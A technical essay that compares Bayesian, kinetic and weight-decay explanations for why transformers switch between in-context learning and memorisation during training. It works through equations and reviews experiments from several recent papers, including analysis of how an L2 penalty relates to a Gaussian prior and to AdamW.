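Adding tasks raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, and the outer exponent enlarges both effects. Suppose that for large tables the complexity term grows as $M^\beta$ and the loss difference shrinks as $M^{-\delta}$. Then $N^*$ grows as $M^{(\beta+\delta)/(1-\alpha)}$, which is faster than linear when $\beta + \delta$ exceeds $1 - \alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets quadruples the crossover time.

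Wurgaft and colleagues found faster-than-linear growth in the balls and urns task. They trained for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, but needed 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The two largest cases switched later than the model predicted. But in Carroll and colleagues' runs, an eightfold increase in tasks, from 16 to 128, multiplied the step of lowest loss on new tasks by only 5.7. That step marks the start of the move away from ridge rather than the crossover, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The learning rate in those runs was also still rising at the time, which compresses the later part of the schedule.

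The model is also relevant to the networks that never left ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues found that in regression with 256 or 512 tasks, transformers moved closer to both the ridge and memorising predictors during training, but faster towards the memorising one. They conclude that the switch might still come after a very long time. Their result shows that memorisation keeps growing at high task diversity, but the networks were also still approaching ridge, so the trend does not establish that they would eventually leave it.

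Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a lower complexity penalty, $\beta$, to wider transformers, and found that it fell exponentially with the width of the MLP layers. If this relationship held at widths outside the fit, it would give the Bayesian model the rule it needs to predict the effect of width. It would not show whether larger models penalise complexity less, as Wurgaft and colleagues suggest, or simply learn to memorise faster.

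The effect of the learning rate is harder to explain with the Bayesian model. With a constant learning rate, some transformers stopped partway between the two predictors, although the posterior should go all the way to memorising. Gradually lowering the learning rate (annealing) brought them closer to the predicted path. Wurgaft and colleagues compare this to slow cooling, which helps some sampling methods settle on the most probable state. But in regression the effect appeared when the learning rate rose to its peak over 500 steps and largely vanished when the rise took 5,000, and in longer runs the networks could level off again. A posterior depends on the prior and the data, not the learning rate, so this sensitivity has to come from the training process.

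### Training is not inference

The main objection to the Bayesian explanation is that gradient descent does not sample from a posterior. It moves a single set of weights downhill and can reach only the solutions on its path. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior "likely false" for real networks. Adding suitable noise to every step would make the claim true in principle, but only with unrealistically long training. Some earlier work related ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches of data, to Bayesian inference. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that this work assumed the loss is quadratic around its minima. That assumption fails for neural networks, and singular learning theory was developed to handle such cases.

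Some evidence supports a looser connection. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared the probability that training ends at a particular function with that function's posterior probability. The two correlated strongly across several standard networks and datasets, and the choice of optimiser made a smaller difference. But this result concerns where training ends, not the order and timing of solutions, which a late switch involves. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions another link, a derivation of SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. However, posterior odds compare the current solution with a distant one, and an update can be approximately Bayesian around the current weights without making that comparison.

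The second part of the objection is that more training steps do not mean more data. In Nanda and colleagues' grokking experiment, the training set never changed, so a Bayesian learner would have had the same posterior before and after the switch, and accumulating evidence cannot explain the switch. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) offers a possible alternative. It analyses gradient descent with added noise on a fixed dataset and finds that the noise pulls the weights towards more degenerate solutions, broadly those with more directions in which the loss stays flat. A network could therefore drift towards a simpler solution without new data, but the noise would be the cause, and its strength would affect the timing.

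When every training step uses new examples, sample size is proportional to the number of steps, but the numbers are still hard to take literally. With 64 tasks, Carroll and colleagues' network had seen 9.4 million sequences when its loss on new tasks began to rise. For the free energy formula to give the two solutions even odds at that point, the difference in their learning coefficients would have to be about 590,000 times the difference in their loss, or 5,900 for a loss difference of 0.01. Carroll and colleagues used the formula only to predict the pattern across task diversities, not these times. Wurgaft and colleagues' exponent $1-\alpha$ partly deals with the problem by letting evidence grow more slowly than the data, but that growth has to be fitted to the network.

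### Two replies

Wurgaft and colleagues reply that their model describes what an ideal learner would do under two constraints, a bias towards simple solutions and an inefficient use of data. They borrow this approach, called rational analysis, from cognitive science, where researchers explain behaviour as the best response to a task given the learner's limits.

This answers the objection that gradient descent never computes a posterior, since the model isn't meant to describe the computation. It is less convincing as evidence that training is nearly optimal, because the strength of the bias and the degree of inefficiency are both fitted to the network's behaviour. Part of the agreement with the "ideal" learner therefore comes from adjusting that learner to match the network. It also doesn't help explain grokking on a fixed dataset, where an effective sample size would have to grow while the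 actual one stayed the same.

The other reply is experimental. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two kinds of transition in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compresses six features into two dimensions. Each feature is represented by an arrow in the plane, and in the main solutions the tips of the arrows form regular polygons. The pentagon, which leaves out one feature, has a loss of 0.06874 and a learning coefficient of 7. The hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a learning coefficient of 8.5.

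The free energy formula predicts that the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at different sample sizes $n$ and saw the change between 600 and 700. The theory therefore gives roughly the right sample size, as well as the right order of solutions, for a true Bayesian learner.

Chen and colleagues next trained the same model with SGD on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at polygon solutions from the same family, and the estimated coefficient rose as the loss fell. But the networks never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior already favoured the hexagon at 1,000 examples. They note that the two solutions may be so far apart, or separated by such a high-loss barrier, that SGD rarely crosses between them.

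They propose that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The posterior may also make moves that training never does. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for most of the transitions they saw in training and was inconclusive for two.

The experiment gives good evidence that both processes move between the same solutions, and that both tend to go from simple, inaccurate ones to complex, accurate ones. It doesn't support using the posterior to predict when a network will switch, because the sample size never changed during training. Chen and colleagues also started many runs near a high-loss solution to make them pass through several others, so the observed order partly depends on the starting point. These transitions happened while the loss was still falling in large steps,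 whereas a late switch comes after the loss is already low. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still treats the link between the theory and the stages of SGD training as a conjecture.

### Description and mechanism

Whether a Bayesian description competes with a mechanistic one depends on where its constants come from. If $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ only reflect how fast a particular transformer learns each predictor, the formula summarises the dynamics, and a kinetic account could explain why the summary works. Wurgaft and colleagues accept these separate roles, calling their account top-down and leaving open how gradient descent produces the trade-off. But then saying that the generalising solution comes first because it is simpler explains less than it seems to, since the prior may just be another way of describing the fact that the network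 learns this solution sooner.

The Bayesian description competes with a mechanistic explanation when it makes predictions before training. Wurgaft and colleagues calculate $\Delta L$ and $K$ without training a network. If the architecture and training procedure are fixed, their formula implies that two sets of tasks with the same $\Delta L$ and the same $K$ for each predictor have the same crossover time. If one set were harder to store through gradient descent, a kinetic account would predict a later switch for that set, and an experiment could show which prediction is right.

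## The kinetic explanation

The kinetic explanation relies mainly on the fact that gradient descent changes the weights only in response to the remaining error. If one strategy already gives the right answers, little error is left, so any other strategy that would give the same answers almost stops improving.

The effect is easy to calculate when two strategies add their outputs. Suppose a network chooses between the labels +1 and −1, and let $z$ be its score for the correct one, so that this label gets probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, and its slope is

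$$\frac{dL}{dz} = -\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

The size of the slope is the probability the network gives to the wrong label. If $z$ is the sum of a memorising part and a copying part, both parts learn from this slope. In an untrained network, that probability is 0.5. Once the memorising part supplies a score of 4.6 by itself, the probability is 0.01, so the copying part learns 50 times more slowly than at the start.

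Gibson and colleagues describe a stronger version for transformers trained on Markov chains. If the network averages the predictions of two circuits, each circuit's weight in the average also scales its gradient. A circuit that falls behind loses weight and then learns even more slowly. When they slowed one circuit, the diversity threshold moved as this account predicts.

### A memorising network and an attention head

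Nguyen and Reddy worked out the mechanism for a task with a fixed list of $M$ items, each a random vector with a random label of +1 or −1. Each training sequence shows $\ell$ labelled items, usually 100, and then repeats one of them without its label. To supply the missing label, the network can copy it from the sequence (ICL) or recall it from its weights (IWL). When the list was much shorter than about 10,000 items, their one-layer transformer memorised the labels and never acquired ICL. With much longer lists, it acquired ICL and did not memorise the labels.

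To explain this, they built a simpler model in which two separate parts add their scores. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network without attention, sees only the query and can memorise its label. An attention head compares the query $x$ with the items $x_j$ in the sequence and adds up their labels $y_j$:

$$z_{\text{att}} = w\sum_j p_j\,y_j, \qquad p_j \propto e^{\beta\,x_j^\top x}.$$

Here $w$ and $\beta$ are single numbers that the model learns. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply attention picks out the matching item, and $w$ sets how strongly the copied label counts. (This $w$ is the $s$ of the section on norm pressure.) In high dimensions, the match receives a share $e^\beta/(e^\beta+\ell-1)$ of the attention. With $\ell=100$ items, the share is 1% at $\beta=0$, 60% at $\beta=5$ and over 99% at $\beta=10$.

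While $w$ and $\beta$ are small, gradient descent changes them approximately as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{\ell}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{\ell}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

The factor $c_1$ is the probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, averaged over the list. It starts at 1/2 and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorises. The factor $c_2$ rises from 1/2 towards 1 and matters little at first. Because $c_1$ multiplies both equations, memorisation slows ICL. ICL has a negligible effect on memorisation at this stage, because the attention head removes only about $1/\ell$ of the loss until it can find the match.

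The equations also explain why ICL appears suddenly. A larger $w$ makes $\beta$ grow faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes both grow faster, so a long plateau ends in a rapid rise.

Since $c_1$ sets the speed of both equations, its effect is like that of a clock that slows down as the MLP memorises. Define

$$I_M(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt'.$$

If the MLP memorises nothing, $c_1$ stays at 1/2 and $I_M(t) = t$. For training that starts at $w=0$ and a small value $\beta_0$, Nguyen and Reddy derive that ICL appears when this clock reaches

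$$t_{\text{ICL}} \approx \ell\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}.$$

The theory gives these times only up to a constant factor.

### Limited capacity or different speeds

The total $I_M(\infty)$ measures how long the MLP takes to memorise the list, and the model acquires ICL only if this total exceeds $t_{\text{ICL}}$. That can happen in two ways.

If the MLP is too small to store every label, the network is capacity-constrained. In that case $c_1$ never reaches zero, so progress towards ICL never stops and the network always acquires it eventually. A long enough tail in the item frequencies can have the same effect, because there are always rare items that the MLP has not memorised.

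If the MLP can store the whole list, the total can be finite, and the outcome depends on how quickly the network acquires ICL relative to how quickly the MLP memorises the list. Such a network can still generalise if it acquires ICL before the MLP has removed the error.

Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs without attention on lists of 500 to 50,000 items to find out which regime applied. In these runs $c_1$ fell fast enough for the total to be finite, although concluding this from finite runs requires some extrapolation. The total grew as $M^{0.7}$, so a list ten times as long takes about five times as long to memorise. The transition in their transformer therefore seems to come from different learning speeds rather than limited capacity. In Gibson and colleagues' larger task, capacity seems to set a second, higher threshold.

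### Tests of the model

The most demanding test combines the two results. At the threshold $M^*$, memorisation takes as long as acquiring ICL, so $M^{*\,0.7}$ should be proportional to $\ell$, and $M^*$ to $\ell^{1/0.7} = \ell^{1.43}$. Doubling the sequence length should multiply the threshold by about 2.7. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 in the original transformer. The agreement is impressive because the 0.7 came from MLPs that were never trained on sequences. It is also hard to explain by capacity alone, since the number of labels an MLP can store does not depend on the sequence length.

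To test the formula for $t_{\text{ICL}}$, they trained about 100 networks at each sequence length, drawing new items at every step so that there was nothing to memorise. The median time to reach 95% ICL accuracy grew linearly with $\ell$, as predicted, and it also did in a two-layer transformer. Some networks took far longer than the median, which the model also predicts because $t_{\text{ICL}}$ depends exponentially on the random starting value $\beta_0$.

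Near the threshold, the model predicts that a small difference in how quickly $c_1$ decays determines whether a network ever acquires ICL. Suppose $c_1$ decays as $\tfrac12 e^{-t/\tau}$, so that the clock never gets past $\tau$, and let $t_{\text{ICL}}$ be 100. The network acquires ICL at time 139 if $\tau = 200$, at time 264 if $\tau = 110$, and at time 466 if $\tau = 101$. If $\tau = 99$, it never does. Only networks very close to the threshold should therefore acquire ICL late. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks, differing only in their random seeds, on 9,666 items for up to 450,000 steps. Most acquired ICL fairly early or not at all.

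Their last test balanced the labels in each sequence. In ordinary sequences, the query's label is slightly more likely to be whichever label is more common in the sequence, and this weak correlation pushes $w$ upwards from the start. If every sequence contains exactly 50 of each label, the push disappears, and $e^\beta$ in the equation for $w$ becomes $e^\beta - 1$, which is zero at $\beta = 0$. Training can then drift to a poor solution where attention avoids the match. With balanced sequences, the transformers much more often failed to acquire ICL, and the threshold rose greatly. An account based only on storage capacity does not predict this, since the list to be memorised is the same size.

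### Why in-context learning fades in this model

All these tests concern which strategy the network acquires first. The fade needs a separate argument. Once the attention head finds the match reliably, the loss is approximately

$$c_3\,e^{-w}, \qquad c_3 = \big\langle e^{-\varphi}\big\rangle,$$

where $\varphi$ is the MLP's score for the correct label and the brackets denote an average over the list. ICL now slows memorisation, because the remaining error contains the factor $e^{-w}$. At $w = 5$, the MLP learns about 150 times more slowly than it would without the attention head.

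Without a penalty, the MLP still memorises and $c_3$ still falls, but $w$ changes at the rate $c_3 e^{-w}$, which is always positive. So $w$ keeps growing, ever more slowly, and ICL persists however well the MLP memorises. Removing the error signal can stop a strategy from improving, but in this model it cannot undo what the network has learned.

With an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda_w$, $w$ instead reaches the balance described in the section on norm pressure:

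$$\frac{dw}{dt} = c_3 e^{-w} - \lambda_w w, \qquad\text{so } w \text{ settles near}\quad W\!\left(\frac{c_3}{\lambda_w}\right).$$

$W$ is the Lambert function, defined by $W(x)e^{W(x)} = x$. When $c_3$ has fallen to $3\lambda_w$, $w$ is about 1 and ICL has largely faded. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments with separate MLPs, $c_3$ fell below $10^{-5}$, so even a weak penalty could in principle make ICL fade.

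A further simplification shows how learning speed and the penalty combine. Suppose the remaining error raises $\varphi$ equally for all items, at $r$ times the rate at which it raises $w$, with $r$ small. While $w$ stays at its balance point, the remaining error $c_3e^{-w}$ equals $\lambda_w w$, so $\varphi$ grows at the rate $r\lambda_w w$. Putting $c_3 = e^{-\varphi}$ into the balance condition then gives

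$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\,r\lambda_w\,\frac{w^2}{1+w}.$$

A fall from $w=5$ to $w=1$ takes about $2.4/(r\lambda_w)$. Halving either the relative speed of memorisation or the penalty doubles the time. The penalty pulls $w$ down, which leaves some error that the MLP can keep learning from.

The transformer results agree on the direction of the effect. Nguyen and Reddy varied the weight decay on the attention layer and recorded when ICL accuracy fell to 90% after reaching 99%. Stronger decay made ICL fade earlier, but decay that was too strong prevented the network from acquiring ICL at all. In some other runs, ICL did not fade before training ended.

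They also checked a prediction that holds throughout the fade. While ICL dominates, the loss on new items is about $e^{-w}$. If the sequence contains no match for the query, attention goes to some other item, whose label is wrong half the time, so the loss is about $w/2$. The second loss should therefore be minus half the logarithm of the first, and the two should swap roles once ICL has faded. The transformer's losses followed this pattern closely. This supports the assumption that the two parts add their scores, but it is little evidence about why ICL faded, since anything that lowered $w$ would produce the same relation.

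Nguyen and Reddy's theory thus combines the kinetic and norm-pressure explanations. Learning speed determines which strategy the network learns first, and norm pressure makes ICL fade. The theory's successful predictions about thresholds and acquisition times support the kinetic part but don't establish what causes the fade.

Other kinetic accounts explain the late switch by a difference in loss instead of the penalty. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains. With 64 chains, the network first learned to infer the transition probabilities from the sequence, and after about 1,000 steps it slowly moved towards retrieving stored chains. Park and colleagues attribute the switch to retrieval's lower loss on the training chains. When the embeddings were four times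 as wide, inference appeared only with 16 times as many chains. The wider network could presumably still represent the inference strategy, so they conclude that it learned retrieval relatively faster. On this account, the general strategy appears only if the network learns it fast enough, and a strategy with lower training loss later replaces it.

### Strategies that share components

Nguyen and Reddy's two parts are separate, and each can only slow the other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Chan and others found strategies that share parts of the network. The team trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, with 20 images per class. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a query. One of the labelled images came from the query's class but was usually a different image from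 the query.

In-context learning (ICL) appeared and then faded. The strategy that replaced it, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), used a stored association between the query and its label but worked only if that label was present in the sequence, so it was not pure in-weights learning. Swapping the labels of the two images showed which strategy was in control, because ICL then gives the swapped label and CIWL gives the label from training. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while control passed gradually from ICL to CIWL.

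Both strategies use the second layer's attention heads to copy a label from the sequence to the output, but they differ in the first layer. For ICL, first-layer heads attend from each label to the image before it, so the second layer can find the label whose image resembles the query. For CIWL, they attend from each label to itself, and the second layer finds the label that the weights associate with the query.

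The team confirmed this by combining layers from different stages of training. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved almost as they originally had, except during the initial plateau. When the team instead fixed the first layer at one stage and let the rest of the network follow its recorded course, the switch stopped at that stage. So changes in the first layer caused the fade.

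Sharing also lets the later strategy help the earlier one. The team trained networks on sequences with random labels, which only ICL can solve, and the networks learned very slowly. They learned quickly when given a second layer from the end of an ordinary run. A second layer from a network trained only on CIWL sequences also worked if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Layers taken later were apparently too specialised. A network with fully formed CIWL did not acquire ICL when the team moved it to ordinary data. Nguyen and Reddy's equations include this blocking effect, but not the speed-up from partly learned CIWL.

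Norm pressure is an unlikely cause of this fade. The paper specifies the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 32 sequences, but mentions no weight decay or L2 penalty. Unless the training code adds one, something else must have caused the fade, as in Singh and colleagues' earlier transformers, which lost ICL with $\lambda = 0$.

The team's mathematical model locates that cause in the loss. Gradient descent learns four vectors with targets $\mathbf a^*, \mathbf b^*, \mathbf c^*, \mathbf d^*$. ICL uses $\mathbf a$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$, while CIWL uses $\mathbf d$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$, so $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ stand for the shared second layer. For each strategy, the model multiplies the entries of its three vectors in every combination and compares the resulting table with the one that the targets give. If $E_{\text{ICL}}$ and $E_{\text{CIWL}}$ are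 the total squared differences, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = \big(E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu_1\big)\,E_{\text{CIWL}} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf a\rVert^2\,\lVert\mathbf d\rVert^2.$$

A strategy works only if all three of its parts are right. The loss multiplies the two strategies' errors, so one good strategy is enough to make it small. The constant $\mu_1$ is the error that remains even when ICL is fully learned. The last term penalizes keeping both first-layer parts, $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf d$. It vanishes when either is zero, however large the other is, which distinguishes it from ordinary norm pressure.

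The team gave $\mathbf d$ 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each, which makes CIWL slower to learn, and set $\mu_1 = \alpha = 0.1$. In most simulations, ICL appeared first and CIWL later replaced it, although a few simulations stayed on the initial plateau. With $\mu_1 = 0$, ICL appeared first and persisted.

A reduced version shows why the switch completes itself. Hold $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ at their targets, let $q$ and $p$ be the fractions of $\mathbf a^*$ and $\mathbf d^*$ that the model has learned, and scale the errors so that an unlearned strategy has an error of 1:

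$$\mathcal L = \big[(1-q)^2+\mu_1\big](1-p)^2 + \alpha\,q^2p^2.$$

If ICL is complete ($q=1$), the loss is lowest at $p = \mu_1/(\mu_1+\alpha) = 0.5$. With $p$ at 0.5, the best $q$ drops to 0.91, which raises the best $p$ to 0.57, and so on until $q=0$ and $p=1$. Each drop in ICL leaves more error for CIWL to learn from. But with $\mu_1 = 0.01$, the same steps stop near $q = 1$ and $p = 0.09$, although CIWL alone would still have a lower loss. In this reduced model, a later strategy needs both a lower final loss and a large enough advantage to displace the first one.

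The value of $\mu_1$ is an assumption, but the team suggested where it might come from. ICL has to match two different images of the same character, whereas CIWL matches an image to a fixed label. When they made the matching image identical to the query, ICL persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer transformer, though ICL had not completely faded in the comparison run either. These results are good evidence that the difficulty of matching causes the fade. They don't isolate the effect of the final loss, because identical images probably also make ICL faster to learn.

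### Learning speed without competition

A difference in learning speed can also produce a late switch when neither strategy slows the other. In Turnbull and Simon's fixed-feature models of the regression task, the target is the memorising solution, which is a sum of components. With squared loss and uncorrelated components, gradient descent reduces the error in component $i$ roughly as $e^{-\mu_i t}$, independently of the others. If one component has $\mu = 1$ and another has $\mu = 0.001$, then by $t = 5$ the model has learned 99% of the first and 0.5% of the second. It takes until about $t = 5{,}000$ to learn 99% of the second.

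In the regression task, the network first learns the average training task. It then learns a term that estimates the task from the examples, which also works on new tasks. The slow components then pull the estimate towards the stored tasks and make it less accurate on new ones. Because the slow components lower the training loss, this order of learning and the later decline on new tasks occur without a penalty.

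The size of the slow components depends on how far the set of training tasks departs from a Gaussian, not only on the number of tasks. Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks in three dimensions with an average of zero and an equal spread in every direction. The fixed-feature network generalised almost perfectly to new tasks and had not memorised the four after a billion samples, although it would with unlimited data.

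They then trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks, adjusting the kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic that is one measure of departure from a Gaussian. When they reduced the kurtosis to 30% of its usual value, the network memorised later than it did on an ordinary set. When they removed the kurtosis entirely, the network kept generalising until training ended.

This comes close to the test proposed at the end of the last section, which compares task sets with the same complexity and the same loss advantage for memorising. Every set had the same number of stored tasks. The two adjusted sets were also symmetric, so half of the tasks determined the rest. The shortest program for the memorising predictor should therefore be shorter for them than for an ordinary set. A prior based on program length would then favour an earlier switch, but the switch came later. Turnbull and Simon show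 that the ideal memorising predictors differed only slightly in their error on new tasks. However, the Bayesian formula uses the loss advantage on training sequences, so a decisive experiment would have to match that as well.

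## When an L2 penalty is a Gaussian prior, and when it is not

If weight decay causes a late switch, supporters of the norm-pressure explanation will credit the L2 penalty, while Bayesians can interpret the same penalty as a Gaussian prior centred on zero. That interpretation is correct only under conditions that many of the experiments described so far do not meet.

### The identity

Suppose that before seeing any data, a Bayesian gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_w^2$. The prior density of a setting $w$ is then proportional to $e^{-\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma_w^2}$. Let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss on example $i$, measured as negative log-probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of each example, so taking negative logarithms gives

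$$-\log P(w\mid\text{data}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(w) + \frac{1}{2\sigma_w^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \text{const}.$$

The weights that minimise the right-hand side are the most probable weights. Statisticians call them the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

Ridge regression, the generalising predictor in the regression task, is an example of an L2 penalty that corresponds to a Gaussian prior. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) derives that when the loss is the summed squared error, the coefficient of $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. The tasks in the regression setting have variance 1, so the ridge formula contains $\sigma^2 I$. Because the coefficient depends on the noise variance, an L2 penalty added to squared error doesn't correspond to any particular prior until someone specifies the noise level.

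### A fixed penalty is not a fixed prior

Training code usually minimises the mean loss rather than the sum. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, divide the whole expression by $n$, which divides the prior term too. Matching that term to the usual penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{n\sigma_w^2}, \qquad \sigma_w^2 = \frac{1}{n\lambda}.$$

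With $\lambda = 0.01$, the implied prior variance is 0.1 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 0.001 at $n = 100{,}000$. A Bayesian with a fixed prior would therefore scale $\lambda$ as $1/n$. A fixed $\lambda$ keeps the relative weights of the average loss and the penalty constant, which amounts to tightening the prior with every new example.

A switch from generalising to memorising can depend on whether $\lambda$ or the prior variance stays fixed as the number of examples, $n$, grows. In the example from the section on norm pressure, the memorising solution had a loss lower by 0.01 and a squared norm higher by 200. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.001, the memorising weights' penalty is higher by 0.1, so the generalising weights have the lower penalised loss for any $n$. If the prior variance stays at 1, the memorising weights have a log-likelihood higher by $0.01n$ and a log prior density lower by 100, so they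 become more probable once $n$ exceeds 10,000.

One could test this by training on datasets of different sizes, with $\lambda$ constant in one series and proportional to $1/n$ in the other. If larger datasets cause the switch even when a constant $\lambda$ should prevent it, the L2 penalty is not the prior that the data are outweighing. The test needs a task where the norms of the two solutions don't depend on $n$. The regression task meets this condition if $M$ is fixed, because the memorising predictor stores the $M$ tasks and not the individual sequences, but modular addition does not, because memorising more sums takes a larger norm.

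The best value of $\lambda$ often falls as $1/n$ in practice, but this is weak evidence for a prior. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, trained two kinds of image network on between 80,000 and 1.28 million pictures and found that the best $\lambda$ fell steeply as the dataset grew. They explain this by treating each weight as a moving average of past updates over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The best averaging time, counted in passes through the dataset, hardly changed. With batches of $B$ examples, a pass takes $n/B$ steps, so a constant averaging time in passes makes the best $\lambda$ proportional to $B/(\eta n)$. A fixed prior also predicts the $1/n$ scaling, but it implies the same $\lambda$ for any batch size, whereas the averaging account predicts that doubling the batch at a fixed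 learning rate doubles the best $\lambda$. Wang and Aitchison kept the batch size constant, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations.

### The most probable point and the most probable region

Minimising a penalised loss finds a single setting of the weights, whereas the free energy measures the probability of a whole region, so the two can favour different solutions.

Suppose a model has one weight, and its loss is zero at both $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. Near $1$ the loss rises as $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, and near $-1$ it rises 10,000 times as steeply, as $5{,}000(w+1)^2$. The two solutions have the same norm, so a penalty on the norm favors neither. With $n = 1{,}000$ and a prior variance of 1, the posterior density is almost equally high at both. Around each solution it is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.032 near $1$ and 0.00032 near $-1$. The region around $1$ is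 100 times as wide, so it holds 99% of the probability.

The norm and the volume can also favour different solutions. Suppose the model has other weights that make the narrow solution's squared norm lower by 4. Its density is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as high. Minimising the penalised loss selects the narrow solution, even though it holds only about 7% of the probability.

Wenzel and colleagues divide the negative log posterior by a temperature $T$, which gives a family of distributions connecting the two criteria. $T = 1$ gives the Bayesian posterior, and $T = 0$ puts all the probability on the most probable points. In the last example, the odds in favour of the narrow solution are $e^{2/T}/100$. They are about 1 to 14 at $T = 1$ and nearly 5 million to 1 at $T = 0.1$, although the most probable point is the same at both temperatures.

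The choice of temperature has large effects in real networks. Wenzel and colleagues sampled the weights of a 20-layer image classifier at several temperatures and averaged the predictions. Temperatures below 0.1 gave clearly better test results than $T = 1$, and so did a single network trained with SGD. This is a reason not to treat a trained network and the Bayesian posterior as interchangeable, though it doesn't show which temperature best describes ordinary training.

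Another problem with the most probable point is that it depends on how the model is parametrised. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, illustrate this with a model that uses the coefficient $a = e^{\theta}$, where the weight $\theta$ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1.44. Before any data, the most probable weight is $\theta = 0$, which gives $a = 1$. But changing variables from $\theta$ to $a$ also changes the density, so the most probable value of $a$ is $e^{-1.44}$, or about 0.24. Qiu and colleagues point out that a suitable reparametrisation can make any setting of the weights the most probable one. A claim that a network prefers the most probable solution is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the parametrisation. Claims about the probability of a region don't have this problem, because the probability that $a$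 lies in any given range is the same under both parametrisations.

### Decoupled weight decay

The identity holds only if the optimiser follows the gradient of the penalised loss. AdamW, which Nanda and colleagues used for their grokking experiments, does not follow that gradient. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* as an alternative to Adam with an L2 penalty.

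For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and it moves the weight by $-\eta\,m/\sqrt v$ (leaving out some small corrections). With an L2 penalty, a step works as follows:

1. Add $\lambda w$ to the gradient of the loss.
2. Update $m$ and $v$ using this sum.
3. Subtract $\eta\,m/\sqrt v$ from the weight.

In AdamW, the decay stays out of the averages:

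1. Update $m$ and $v$ using the gradient of the loss alone.
2. Subtract $\eta\,m/\sqrt v$ from the weight.
3. Subtract $\eta\lambda$ times the old weight as well.

With the L2 penalty, Adam divides the shrinking term $\lambda w$ by $\sqrt v$, just as it divides the loss gradient. Suppose two weights both equal 1, $\lambda$ is 0.001, and the loss gradients fluctuate around zero with a typical size of 1 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. With the L2 penalty, the first weight shrinks by about $0.001\eta$ per step and the second by about $0.1\eta$. With AdamW, both shrink by $0.001\eta$.

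Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no L2 coefficient makes the two methods equivalent. They also show what AdamW would minimise if the divisor for each weight were a constant $s_i$:

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i w_i^2.$$

The gradient of this penalty is $\lambda s_i w_i$, and dividing it by $s_i$ leaves $\lambda w_i$, which is AdamW's weight-decay term. The corresponding prior would be a Gaussian with variance $1/(n\lambda s_i)$, narrower for weights with larger gradients. But in practice the divisors $s_i$ come from the training data and change at every step, so this Gaussian can't represent a belief held before seeing the data.

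Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, identify a different objective. They prove that if AdamW converges when every step uses the whole dataset, it converges to a stationary point of the original loss, subject to every weight lying between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$. The bound arises because an Adam step is at most about $\eta$ in size, and decay cancels a step of that size when $|w| = 1/\lambda$. In Bayesian terms, this constraint resembles a uniform prior over a box, which doesn't favor small weights within it.

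Norm pressure can still operate inside the box. In Musat's two-weight model, both weights always receive the same gradient, so Adam rescales both gradients equally and decay still shrinks the difference between the weights. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the box extends from $-10$ to $10$ and contains both $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$, but AdamW still moves from the first towards the second. The theorem limits where training can end but doesn't determine which permitted point it reaches. Norm pressure can therefore explain AdamW's movement even though a Gaussian prior misdescribes its objective.

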